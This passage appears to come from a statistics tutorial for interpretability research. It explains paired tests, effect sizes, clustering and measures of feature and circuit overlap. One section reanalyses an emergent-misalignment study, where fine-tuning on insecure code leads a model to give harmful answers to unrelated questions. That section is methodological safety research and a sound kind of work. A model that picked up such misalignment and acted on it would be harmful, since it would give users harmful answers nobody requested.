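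They treat d_z values above 0.8 as large and report values as high as 13, but if the paired values had a correlation of 0.9, a d_z of 0.8 would be a d of only 0.36. They also take the larger values for features than for neurons as evidence that features separate the facts better. A larger d_z could come from a wider gap or from differences that vary less from pair to pair. Telling these apart would require the correlations or the standard deviations within each condition.

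Some statisticians call d_z an overestimate, because the correlation makes an effect easier to detect without making it bigger. Lakens considers d_z defensible when the question is about change within individuals, and it is the right effect size for calculating how many pairs a study needs. For reporting, he generally recommends dividing the mean difference by the average of the two standard deviations instead. In the example this gives 0.31, the same as d to two decimal places.

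The same ten ratings of each of two movies can give different values of d and d_z. If 20 different people gave the ratings, d is 1.13, and a replication would need 44 people for a 95% chance of detecting the effect. If the same ten people rated both movies, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.73, d_z is 1.50, and a replication would need eight people for the same chance.

### The paired t-test and the sign-flip test

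The paired t-test tests the null hypothesis that the mean difference is zero. It divides the mean difference by its standard error, $s_{\text{diff}}/\sqrt{n}$, and compares the result with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, t is 3.99 and p is 0.005. The test assumes that the differences are independent and roughly normal, but the original activations can have any distribution. Normality matters little with many pairs unless there are extreme outliers, but it does matter with the eight pairs in the example, which are too few to check it.

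A sign-flip permutation test does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. If the choice of phrasing had no effect, the A and B labels within each pair would be interchangeable, and a difference of 0.3 could just as well have been −0.3. The researcher therefore flips the signs of the differences in every possible combination, recalculates the mean each time, and counts how often the new mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

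Eight pairs give 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. The observed differences add up to 3.1, and they would add up to 3.3 if all were positive. Three combinations give a total of 3.1 or more: the one with no negative signs, and the two where the only negative sign is on a difference of size 0.1. Reversing every sign in these gives three combinations with totals of −3.1 or less, so p = 6/256 ≈ 0.023.

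The sign-flip test's p-value here is more than four times the t-test's. The t-test assumes the differences are normally distributed to estimate how unlikely the result is, whereas the sign-flip test can only count combinations of signs. With eight pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. With five pairs it is 2/32, or 0.06, so no result could reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

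### The permutation floor

With 75 pairs there are about 4 × 10²² combinations, so researchers try a random sample of B of them. Nadaf uses B = 10,000 and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of flips at least as extreme as the observed mean}}{B + 1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the observed arrangement, which is also possible under the null hypothesis. Without it, the formula could give p = 0, which no finite number of flips can justify.

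The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), here 0.00009999. A p-value this small means only that none of the 10,000 random flips matched the observed result. The true value could be far smaller, and two results with this p-value may differ greatly in strength. More flips lower the minimum, but only to the limit set by the number of pairs. With eight pairs, a million random flips would still sample the same 256 combinations.

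### Tests based on ranks and signs

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the differences with their ranks. The researcher ranks the differences from smallest to largest absolute value, gives tied values their average rank, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. In the example, the two differences of size 0.1 share rank 1.5. One of them is the only negative difference, so the negative ranks add up to 1.5. Of the 256 combinations of signs, three have a negative rank sum of 1.5 or less and another three have a positive rank sum of 1.5 or less, so p is again 6/256.

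Software may give a different p-value for these data. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 1.0 − 0.9 and 1.7 − 1.6 differ by about 10⁻¹⁶. A program that doesn't round the differences first won't detect the tie, so it will give the negative difference rank 1 and report p = 4/256.

Ranks limit the influence of outliers. If the largest difference were 7.0 instead of 0.7, the Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.023, but the paired t-test p-value would rise from 0.005 to 0.20, for the same reason that an outlier can lower d.

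The Wilcoxon test also requires the differences to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. It tests whether the median difference is zero only if the distribution is symmetric, though papers often describe it as a test of the median. Suppose a new phrasing raises a feature's activation by 0.1 on 45 prompts and lowers it by 0.9 on five. The mean difference is zero, but the Wilcoxon test gives p of about 0.00002. The median difference is 0.1, so the rejection is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the phrasing raises average activation.

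The sign-flip test needs the same symmetry for its p-value to be exact. If the phrasing makes no difference on any prompt, symmetry follows because the labels are interchangeable. If the null hypothesis is only that the average difference is zero, the p-value is approximate, but the approximation improves with more pairs. In the 50-prompt example, the test gives p = 1 because the observed mean is zero.

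The sign test does not assume that the differences are symmetrically distributed. Its null hypothesis is that a nonzero difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the p-value is the probability that fair coin flips would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Seven positives out of eight gives p = 18/256 = 0.07. This is weaker evidence than the other tests give because the sign test ignores the fact that the one negative difference is tied for the smallest.

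With SAE features, many differences are exactly zero. The sign test and the usual version of the Wilcoxon test drop these pairs. If a feature is active on only 20 of 300 prompts, the test effectively uses 20 pairs, and a paper should report both numbers.

### The paired bootstrap

A bootstrap imitates collecting new data by drawing from the data already collected. For n matched pairs, the researcher draws n pairs at random with replacement, keeping both members of each pair together, and calculates the mean difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these means form a 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis that the mean difference is zero. The method assumes that the pairs are independent and numerous enough to represent the population.

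Eight pairs are too few for a reliable bootstrap. In the example, the bootstrap interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.55, which is narrower than the t-test's interval of 0.16 to 0.62. Bootstrap p-values are even less reliable. One common method doubles the share of bootstrap means at or below zero, which here gives about 0.00007. That is far below 0.008, the smallest p-value the sign-flip test can produce with eight pairs, and eight differences can't justify so small a value without strong assumptions about their distribution.

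He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had many more pairs in *SAEExplainer*. They trained a language model to explain SAE features and compared its explanations with Neuronpedia's default ones for 300 features of Llama-3.1-8B. One score measures whether a judge model, given an explanation, can pick out the text written while the feature was amplified. The judge picked out the right text for 76.0% of features with the new explanations and 69.3% with the default ones. Resampling features 10,000 times gave a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.7 percentage points for the gain, with p = 0.036.

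This interval covers uncertainty from sampling features, but not from variation between training runs. In a separate check on a Gemma model, He and colleagues retrained the explainer with four random seeds, and the same score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If retraining adds as much variation on the Llama model, the standard error of the gain rises from about 3.1 to 3.6 points and p rises to about 0.06. Nadaf includes a term for this variation in the intervals for comparisons between separately trained models.

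### McNemar's test for features that are active or not

Sometimes the outcome in each condition is just yes or no, such as whether a feature is active at all. McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose members disagree. Suppose a researcher runs 100 prompts in two phrasings:

| | Active in B | Inactive in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Active in A** | 30 | 15 |
| **Inactive in A** | 5 | 50 |

The feature is active on 45 of 100 prompts in A and 35 in B. The two phrasings agree on 80 prompts, so the gap comes entirely from the other 20. The feature is active only in A on 15 of these and only in B on 5. Under the null hypothesis that the feature is active equally often in both conditions, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven has probability 0.04. An unpaired comparison of 45% with 35% gives p = 0.15.

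For larger samples there is an approximate version, where b and c are the two disagreement counts:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Researchers compare the test statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here the statistic is 5.0, which gives p = 0.025, but the approximation is still rough with 20 disagreements. Both versions of the test assume only that the pairs are independent.

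He and colleagues also score each feature as yes or no, so McNemar's test would suit their data. The width of their interval implies that the two explanations led to different outcomes for about 86 of the 300 features, split about 53 to 33. With those counts, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04, close to their bootstrap result.

Converting activations to yes-or-no values can discard most of the evidence. In the eight-pair example, if we count the feature as active when it is above 2.0, the phrasings disagree only on prompt 1, and McNemar's test gives p = 1.

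The results for the eight pairs, using two-sided tests, are:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Assumption beyond independent pairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Mean difference is zero | Roughly normal differences, or many pairs | 0.005 |
| Sign-flip | Labels within a pair are interchangeable | Differences symmetric around zero | 0.023 |
| Wilcoxon | Differences are centered on zero | Differences symmetric around zero | 0.023 |
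| Sign test | Positive and negative differences equally likely | None | 0.070 |
| Paired bootstrap | Mean difference is zero | Enough pairs to represent the population | 0.00007 (unreliable) |
| McNemar, active above 2.0 | Equally often active in both conditions | None | 1 |

Researchers should choose a test before seeing the results, so that they don't run all six and report the most favorable. The sign-flip test is a sensible default for a mean difference, and the sign test is useful when only the direction of each difference is trustworthy.

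### A consistent difference can be small

In Nadaf's published study of emergent misalignment, the paired and unpaired analyses look like results from different experiments. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Earlier work had found that the effect mostly disappears if the same code is presented as teaching material for a security course. Nadaf asked whether the two versions already differ at the first step of training.

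Each test prompt had one misaligned answer and one aligned answer. Nadaf calculated how fast the first training step would raise the log-probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. This measure uses the model's gradients rather than its activations, but the statistics work the same way. The test prompts were grouped into 75 clusters, each with one value for the insecure code and one for the educational version.

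The two values had a correlation of 0.99 across clusters. The mean difference was 1.30 million in the study's units, with a standard deviation of 2.58 million. The same data can be summarized in two ways:

| | Within pairs | Ignoring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | d_z = 0.50 | d = 0.08 |
| How often insecure code scores higher | 69% of clusters | 54% of random pairings |
| p-value | 0.0001, the floor for 10,000 flips | about 0.62 |

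The 54% corresponds to the reported Cliff's delta of 0.075. Nadaf says that paired designs use a paired form of Cliff's delta, but this value must be the unpaired form, because the paired form would be 0.39 with 52 clusters positive and 23 negative.

The left column measures how consistent the difference is across prompts. For most prompts, the insecure version pushes the model further toward misaligned answers, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The right column measures the size of the difference relative to the variation between prompts, and by that measure it is tiny. The gap is about 7% of the level that both versions share. Training on harmless chat produced a stronger push than insecure code did, by nearly three times the gap between the two code versions.

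A second comparison in the study shows that size and consistency can rank effects in opposite orders. The mean difference between insecure and secure code was 0.88 million, smaller than in the educational comparison. But it was more consistent, with a larger d_z of 0.89, and it was positive in 84% of clusters.

The small difference at the first step also did not predict which version would produce more misaligned behavior. After further training, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version. Readers who saw only d_z and the p-value would overestimate how much the framing matters. Reporting the mean difference in original units, d, and the share of positive pairs would correct this.

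### When pairs are not independent

All of these tests assume that the pairs are independent. Neighboring tokens and repeated answers to one question violate this assumption, as do paraphrases of a prompt, which share nearly all of its meaning. Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters.

If each cluster has k observations with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the overall mean is larger than the independent-data formula suggests by a factor of

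$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With eight questions, 50 answers each and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 10.8, so the 400 answers carry about as much information as 37 independent ones. Adding answers per question helps less and less, but adding questions continues to help.

In a paired design, ρ is the correlation between the differences. It can be much lower than the correlation between the original values because pairing removes whatever raises or lowers the values in both conditions together. The remaining problem is that the condition's effect may vary from cluster to cluster.

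The simplest remedy is again to average within each cluster first. This gives every cluster equal weight, so it can change the estimate. In Nadaf's study, the misalignment rate of one fine-tuned model was 27.7% when averaged over prompt clusters and 23.0% when averaged over answers. The permutation method can also work on the original observations if the researcher flips all the signs in a cluster together, and the bootstrap can if the researcher resamples whole clusters.

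The other common remedy is a clustered standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\sum_{i \in g}(x_i - \bar{x})\right)^2}$$

N is the number of observations, G is the number of clusters, and each observation $x_i$ is a difference. The inner sum adds up the deviations from the overall mean within a cluster before squaring, so deviations that share a sign accumulate and unrelated ones mostly cancel. The formula reduces to the ordinary standard error when every cluster has one observation, and it becomes unreliable when there are only a few clusters.

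The choice of cluster can substantially change the standard error and p-value, as in the emergent-misalignment comparison. Nadaf divides the 75 prompt clusters into 23 categories, and the differences vary by category. All five clusters in the "quick buck" category have positive differences, averaging 3.8 million, while the 13 in the "vulnerable user" category average −0.1 million. Applying the formula to the published category means raises the standard error from 0.30 million to 0.46 million. The t-statistic falls from 4.3 to 2.8, and p rises from about 0.00004 to 0.01.

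This check is rough because one of the categories is "other". The result still favors a real difference, but much less strongly. The smaller standard error is appropriate for a claim about new prompts from the same mix of categories, but a claim about prompts in general needs the larger one because the next study might use different categories.

Clustering can also undermine a claim that an effect is negligible. Nadaf argued that one effect was negligible because its 95% interval, from −0.33 to 0.14 standard deviations, lay entirely within a band of ±0.4 set in advance. Nadaf calculated that interval as if the 195 test items were independent, although they came from only 75 prompts. If items from the same prompt were near copies, the interval would widen to about −0.48 to 0.28 and extend outside the band. Nadaf acknowledges the problem and instead makes the weaker claim that the effect was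 not significant.

No test can make up for having very few clusters. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026) compared a plain translation prompt with one that also gave the model a role, an audience and a purpose. The detailed prompt scored higher on quality in all 12 pairs, with a mean of 8.66 out of 10 against 7.84 for the plain prompt. The Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0005, the minimum for 12 pairs (2/4096). The effect size, calculated as the sum of the positive ranks minus the sum of the negative ranks, divided by the sum of all ranks, was 1, the maximum.

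The 12 pairs came from only four newspaper editorials, each translated using prompts in three languages. If a detailed prompt helps with a particular editorial, it probably helps in all three languages. Counting each editorial once leaves four pairs, for which the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

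## Are the same features active in both conditions?

Effect sizes and paired tests examine one feature at a time. To find out whether two conditions activate the same features, researchers usually list the active features in each condition and measure how much the lists overlap. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. An overlap of 0.2 can be no more than chance in one comparison, while a smaller overlap of 0.15 can be a thousand times the chance level in another.

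### Jaccard, Dice and the overlap coefficient

Suppose one condition has a active features and the other has b, with r features active in both. Three measures are common:

$$J = \frac{r}{a+b-r}, \qquad D = \frac{2r}{a+b}, \qquad O = \frac{r}{\min(a,b)}$$

The Jaccard index J divides the number of shared features by the number active in either condition. The Dice coefficient D divides the same count by the average size of the two sets, and the overlap coefficient O divides it by the size of the smaller set. All three range from 0 to 1.

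If each condition has 10 active features and 4 are in both, J is 4/16 = 0.25, while D and O are both 0.4. Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs of sets in the same order, because each determines the other:

$$J = \frac{D}{2-D}, \qquad D = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

When the two sets are the same size, D is the share of each set that also appears in the other. A Jaccard index of 0.5 therefore means that two-thirds of the features in each set are also in the other.

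The Jaccard index is harder to interpret when the sets differ in size, because J cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. If one condition has 10 active features, the other has 40, and all 10 are among the 40, J is again 0.25 and D is again 0.4. The same scores can therefore describe two sets of equal size that mostly differ or a small set that lies entirely inside a larger one. The overlap coefficient distinguishes these cases, since it is 1 in the second, but it is erratic for very small sets, and a set with one feature can only score 0 or 1. It is safest to report both set sizes and the share of each set found in the other, here 100% and 25%.

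These measures work for any sets, including the connections in a circuit or an input's nearest neighbors in two representations.

### Which features count as active

One way to form a set is to include every feature whose activation exceeds a threshold, often zero. A barely active feature then counts as much as the strongest one, and a slight change near the threshold can add or remove a feature. The learned thresholds of JumpReLU SAEs reduce this problem. In one layer of Gemma-3-27B, Karne found that the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs.

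The alternative is to take the k features with the highest activations. This makes the sets equal in size and easier to compare, but it hides how many features were active. If a text activates 300 features, a top-20 list omits 280 of them. If it activates only 12, the last eight places go to features with zero activation, selected by how the software breaks ties. The features ranked 20th and 21st may also be nearly equal, so it is worth checking several values of k.

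When a condition contains many texts, the researcher must also decide whether to compare texts in pairs and average the scores, or build one set of active features per condition. If that set includes every feature active on *any* text, it grows with the number of texts, for the same reason that max pooling inflates overlap.

### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose two sets of k features are random draws from a dictionary of N. Each feature in the first set has a probability of k/N of being in the second, so the expected number of shared features is k × k/N, or k²/N. Putting this into the Jaccard formula gives

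$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

If 10 of 100 features are active in each condition, one shared feature is expected by chance, which gives a J of about 0.05. If 22 of 16,384 are active, 0.03 shared features are expected, and J is about 0.0007. The chance value of J depends only on the share of the dictionary that is active. It is 0.005 when that share is 1% and 0.23 when it is 38%.

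The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of sharing exactly r features:

$$P(r) = \frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{N-k}{k-r}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of possible second sets. The numerator is the number of those with r features from the first set and the remaining k − r from outside it. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities for the observed r and all larger values. For 4 shared features with k = 10 and N = 100, p is 0.008.

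In a large dictionary, almost any overlap is statistically significant. If two top-20 lists from a dictionary of 16,384 features share just two features, J is 0.05 and the p-value is about 0.0003. This result rules out only the hypothesis that the lists are independent random draws from the whole dictionary, which was already implausible.

### Lift and the Kuncheva index

Lift is the observed overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance. If the two conditions share four features and chance predicts one, the lift is 4. Dividing the observed Jaccard index by the one expected by chance instead gives 0.25/0.053 = 4.75, so a paper should state which ratio it uses. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports the Jaccard version, where 1 means the overlap expected by chance.

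Lift has no fixed maximum. Two identical sets of 10 features from 100 have a lift of 10, while two identical sets of 20 from 16,384 have a lift of 819. If the two sets of 20 shared only one feature, their lift would still be 41.

The Kuncheva index subtracts chance instead of dividing by it, then rescales so that identical sets score 1:

$$K = \frac{r - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N} = \frac{rN-k^2}{k(N-k)}$$

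With 4 shared features, k = 10 and N = 100, K is (4 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.33. K averages 0 for sets chosen at random and is negative for sets that share fewer features than expected by chance. Kuncheva proposed K in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007) for procedures that pick a few useful variables out of many. If such a procedure picks different variables whenever the data change slightly, its choices are hard to trust. According to *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021), Kuncheva took values above 0.5 to indicate high stability.

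The index requires both sets to have the same size, which rules out sets formed with a threshold. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 measures of this kind against five requirements. A measure should accept sets of any size, increase as the sets agree more, have fixed bounds, reach its maximum only when all sets are identical, and have a constant average under random selection. None of the 15 met all five. Their own measure does:

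$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_f s_f^2}{\frac{\bar{k}}{N}\left(1-\frac{\bar{k}}{N}\right)}$$

Here $\bar{k}$ is the average set size, and $s_f^2$ is the sample variance of a variable that is 1 when feature f is in a set and 0 otherwise. A feature found in every set or in none has zero variance, so only disagreements lower the score. The denominator is the variance that random selection would produce. In the running example, 12 features are in exactly one of the two sets, and each has a variance of 0.5. Φ is therefore 1 − 0.06/0.09 = 0.33, the same as K. The measure also works for more than two sets, and confidence intervals are available for it.

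For SAE dictionaries, however, these corrections change almost nothing, because features selected uniformly at random would overlap very little. If two texts each activate 22 of 16,384 features and share 11, the Dice coefficient is 0.500 and K is 0.499.

### Features that are active on nearly everything

Some features are active far more often than others, so uniform random selection is the wrong baseline. If feature i is active on a share $p_i$ of texts, two unrelated texts share $\sum_i p_i^2$ active features on average. This equals k²/N only if all features are equally common, and is larger otherwise.

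Features that are active on every text can raise J far above the uniform baseline. Suppose each text activates 22 of 16,384 features, and the same five are always among them, perhaps because they respond to something as generic as the end of a sentence. Those five alone give any two texts a J of 5/39 ≈ 0.13, nearly 200 times the uniform baseline.

The most direct remedy is to measure the overlap between unrelated texts as a baseline. If the study compares sentences with their translations, the researcher also compares each sentence with the translation of a different sentence. The unrelated texts should match the related ones in language, format and length. Otherwise the baseline will be too low, and the researcher will attribute overlap to shared meaning when it comes from shared formatting.

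Another option is to match random sets for firing rate by replacing every feature in one set with a random feature that is active on about the same share of texts. A stricter version starts from a table with one row per text and one column per feature. The researcher finds two texts and two features where the first text activates feature A but not B and the second activates B but not A, then swaps them so that the first activates B and the second activates A. After thousands of swaps, the pairings of texts and features are random, but each text still has the same number of active features, and each feature is still active on the same number of texts. Ecologists shuffle tables of species and sites in the same way.

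Matching for firing rate removes only the effect of common features. A baseline from unrelated texts also accounts for groups of features that occur together, such as those for Russian grammar, so it is usually stricter.

### One language in two scripts

Karne's study shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic scripts, and software can convert one into the other, which let Karne vary the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning fixed.

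The study used 300 sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Every version came with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence in the same language and script, matched in length to within three words, for a total of 3,600 texts. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them and corrected 29% of the Serbian ones. Karne computed the Jaccard index between the sets of features active at the last token, at each of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers.

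| What differs | Texts compared | Mean J across layers | Shared features, if each set has 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian versions, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
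| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

The last two rows test whether the overlap reflects meaning. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase have only their content in common, yet the Jaccard index of their active features is three times that of unrelated sentences. If the uniform baseline of 0.0007 were used instead, the lift would be more than 500.

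Karne also reports that the overlap for shared meaning peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The abstract gives this peak alongside the 0.13 baseline, but the baseline is an average over all layers, and the corresponding average for shared meaning is 0.39.

The other rows separate the factors less clearly. Translating a sentence changes its words as well as its language, so the 0.50 is not the effect of language alone. The wording comparison used English while the script comparison used Serbian, and feature sets may generally overlap more in one language than in the other. Cyrillic text also splits into more tokens than Latin text, but the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

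The ordering was the same in other models and dictionaries, but the values differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a different type of SAE, the script overlap was 0.48 instead of 0.73. All the overlaps were lower in a Gemma dictionary 16 times as wide. Jaccard indices from different SAEs are therefore comparable only if each has its own baseline.

Karne also followed individual features, selecting those that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described content. At layer 16, these features were also active on about 22% of unrelated English sentences, despite having specific labels such as "airport" and "historical events". In a dictionary where 22 of 16,384 features are active at a time, the average feature would be active only 0.13% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because common features were more likely to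 be selected, but it shows that firing rates are far from uniform.

Karne then counted how often the selected features were inactive on the Serbian version of the same sentence. At layer 53 this happened 30.1% of the time, compared with 7.3% for an English paraphrase. The selection favored English and Russian, which explains some of that gap. It favored neither Serbian script, but features were still inactive more often on Cyrillic (34.6%) than on Latin (25.6%). The Jaccard index could not have shown this because it is symmetric, giving the same value whichever script loses features.

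### Reading the overlaps in GPT-2 and Gemma

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compared GPT-2 small with Gemma 2 9B on short texts that put the same content in different forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The texts covered seven topics in two or three forms each, giving 19 pairs of forms within a topic. For each form, the paper picked five "specialist" features that were active on its texts and rarely active on texts about other topics. It then computed the Jaccard index for each pair of forms.

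The mean was 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma. Specialists that perfectly detected meaning would score 1.0, so the post concludes that specialists in both models mainly detect form.

Two sets of five can only score 0, 1/9, 2/8, 3/7, 4/6 or 1, depending on how many features they share, so no pair scored 0.151. According to the post, 6 of the 19 pairs shared nothing in GPT-2 and 7 of the 19 in Gemma. If every set has five features, these figures imply that the pairs share a total of 21 to 23 features in GPT-2 and 25 or 26 in Gemma, out of a possible 95. The gap between the models is two to five features, which is too small to support any conclusion about model size.

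The low means are also far above chance. GPT-2's dictionary has 24,576 features, so two random sets of five would have a J of about 0.0001. Comparing unrelated topics would not give a much higher baseline, because specialists were chosen for being inactive on other topics. The forms therefore share some specialists because of their common topic.

A score of 1.0 is not a realistic maximum either. With about 34 texts per form, choosing five specialists from each half of a form's texts would probably not give the same five both times. If the two halves shared three specialists, the highest score one could reasonably expect between *different* forms would be 0.43.

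The post also compared the 20 features with the highest average activation, whether or not they were specialists. The overlap was 18.9% in GPT-2 and 60.3% in Gemma. These percentages are shares of each list, like the Dice coefficient for sets of equal size, so they are not on the same scale as the Jaccard indices. On the Dice scale, the specialists in GPT-2 overlap by 22% to 24%, slightly more than the most active features do, although a Jaccard index of 0.151 looks smaller than 18.9%.

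Gemma's 60.3% overlap may come mostly from features that are active on everything, rather than from shared meaning. Each text activated 7% to 38% of Gemma's features, compared with about 1% of GPT-2's. The average cosine similarity between activations for texts on different topics was about 0.7 or higher in Gemma and 0.14 in GPT-2. The useful baseline is the overlap between top-20 lists from different topics. If that were 55% in Gemma, a shared topic would add very little.

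### Overlap of ordered lists

Top-k sets ignore order, so agreement on the first feature counts no more than agreement on the twentieth. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

$A_d$ is the share of the top d features that the two lists have in common. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. The average depth of the comparison is 1/(1 − p), which is 2 ranks for p = 0.5 and 10 for p = 0.9.

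Suppose two lists of five share three features. If these are the first three in both lists, in the same order, the values of $A_d$ are 1, 1, 1, 3/4 and 3/5. With p = 0.5, their weighted sum over the first five ranks is 0.94. If the shared features are instead the last three in both lists, again in the same order, the values are 0, 0, 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the weighted sum is 0.09. The Jaccard index is 3/7 in both cases.

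The result depends on p, which the researcher should choose before looking at the lists. For random orderings of N features, the expected value is the average depth divided by N, or about 0.0006 for p = 0.9 and 16,384 features. This uniform baseline is again too easy to exceed, because features strongly active on every text rank near the top of both lists.

Rank-biased overlap suits SAE features better than a rank correlation over the whole dictionary, where the many inactive features are all tied.

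### When equivalent features replace one another

Overlap can also be low because two conditions use different features that carry the same information. In the audit of GPT-2 small, four features that all tracked the word "keys" ranked first in different runs. Comparing only the top feature from each run would have given zero overlap between many of those runs, even though the finding was the same each time.

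The same thing happens outside neural networks. *TangledFeatures* (2025) studied feature selection methods for predicting the angles of molecular bonds. One standard method often selected a different one of several redundant distances each time the data changed, which lowered its Kuncheva index. One remedy is to group features whose activations are strongly correlated across texts and compare the groups. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem.

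Comparisons between SAEs are harder still. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. Even when two SAEs learn the same feature, it will have a different number in each, so comparing lists of feature numbers would give an overlap near zero. The researcher first has to match features by their activations on the same texts or by their decoder vectors, and the overlap depends on how close a match must be to count.

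Comparing two conditions is simpler with one SAE for both. Repeating the analysis with an SAE trained from another seed is still a valuable check. The features will differ, but the overlap between conditions, relative to its baseline, should be similar.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that reproduces much of the model's behavior on a task. If the circuits found in two conditions share few connections, the model may still perform the task the same way in both.

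Circuits can differ substantially even when the model and task stay the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeatedly extracted circuits for three standard tasks from GPT-2 small and two Llama models. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.79 when they generated new data, 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, and 0.56 when they resampled the original data with replacement. They tentatively suggest a mean of at least 0.8 under resampling as the threshold for calling a circuit stable.

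Changing the extraction settings lowered the overlap (J) to as little as 0.071, but the circuits in that comparison had only nine and six connections and shared one, out of 14 distinct connections in total. The nine-connection circuit also disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so we can learn little from it about how the model does the task. Another comparison, with a J of 0.086, is more informative. Its circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three, although their sizes allowed a J of up to 0.36. Both matched the full model on about 80% of inputs.

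In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether low overlap implies a different mechanism. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. There were five conditions. Four each drew words from a single frequency band, ranging from fairly rare to very common, and the fifth mixed all four bands. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

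For the smallest and largest models, the figures are as follows. The last three columns treat all circuits in a model as equally large:

| Model | Connections kept | J between bands | J within a band | J by chance | Lift between bands | Kuncheva index between bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 30.9% | 0.763 | 0.795 | 0.18 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8% | 0.366 | 0.385 | 0.014 | 26 | 0.52 |

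Lift is higher in the large model because the chance baseline there is low. The Kuncheva index, which measures how much of the possible agreement the circuits achieve, is higher in the small model.

Nearly all of the apparent disagreement between rare and common words also appears between two extractions from the same band. In the large model, similarity is 0.366 across bands and only 0.385 within a band, so the 0.366 alone would exaggerate how much the connections differ by word frequency. The difference of 0.019 is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the other models had gaps of 0.013 to 0.032.

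Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differing connections were specialized. They started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The average improvement on words from other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on words from the added connections' own band, which suggests that these connections were mostly not specialized. In the four larger models, connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

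Circuits for rarer words were also somewhat larger in those four models, and they tended to contain a larger share of the common-word circuits' connections than the common-word circuits contained of theirs. In the largest model, the rare-word circuits reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while the common-word circuits reached 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits' extra connections are a simpler explanation for this asymmetry than specialization. In a second task, on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry did not recur.

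A test that finds no specialization is convincing only if the test can detect specialization where it exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for using memorized answers. In six of these models, disabling components confirmed that the rules depended on different parts of the network. In those six, the circuits for the two rules differed in both their connections and their performance on each other's inputs.

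Low overlap alone is therefore weak evidence for a second mechanism. The evidence is stronger if the overlap is well below that between repeated extractions from one condition, and if each circuit fails on the other condition's inputs. The copying test could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points. It also compared connections between whole components, so the model could still use different SAE features inside the same component for rare and common words.

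## Do two changes point in the same direction?

Two conditions can share few active features and still change a network's activations in the same way. Comparing directions in activation space can detect this without matching features. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 0, 4) and (4, 3, 0), the sum is 12 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 12/25 = 0.48, an angle of about 61°.

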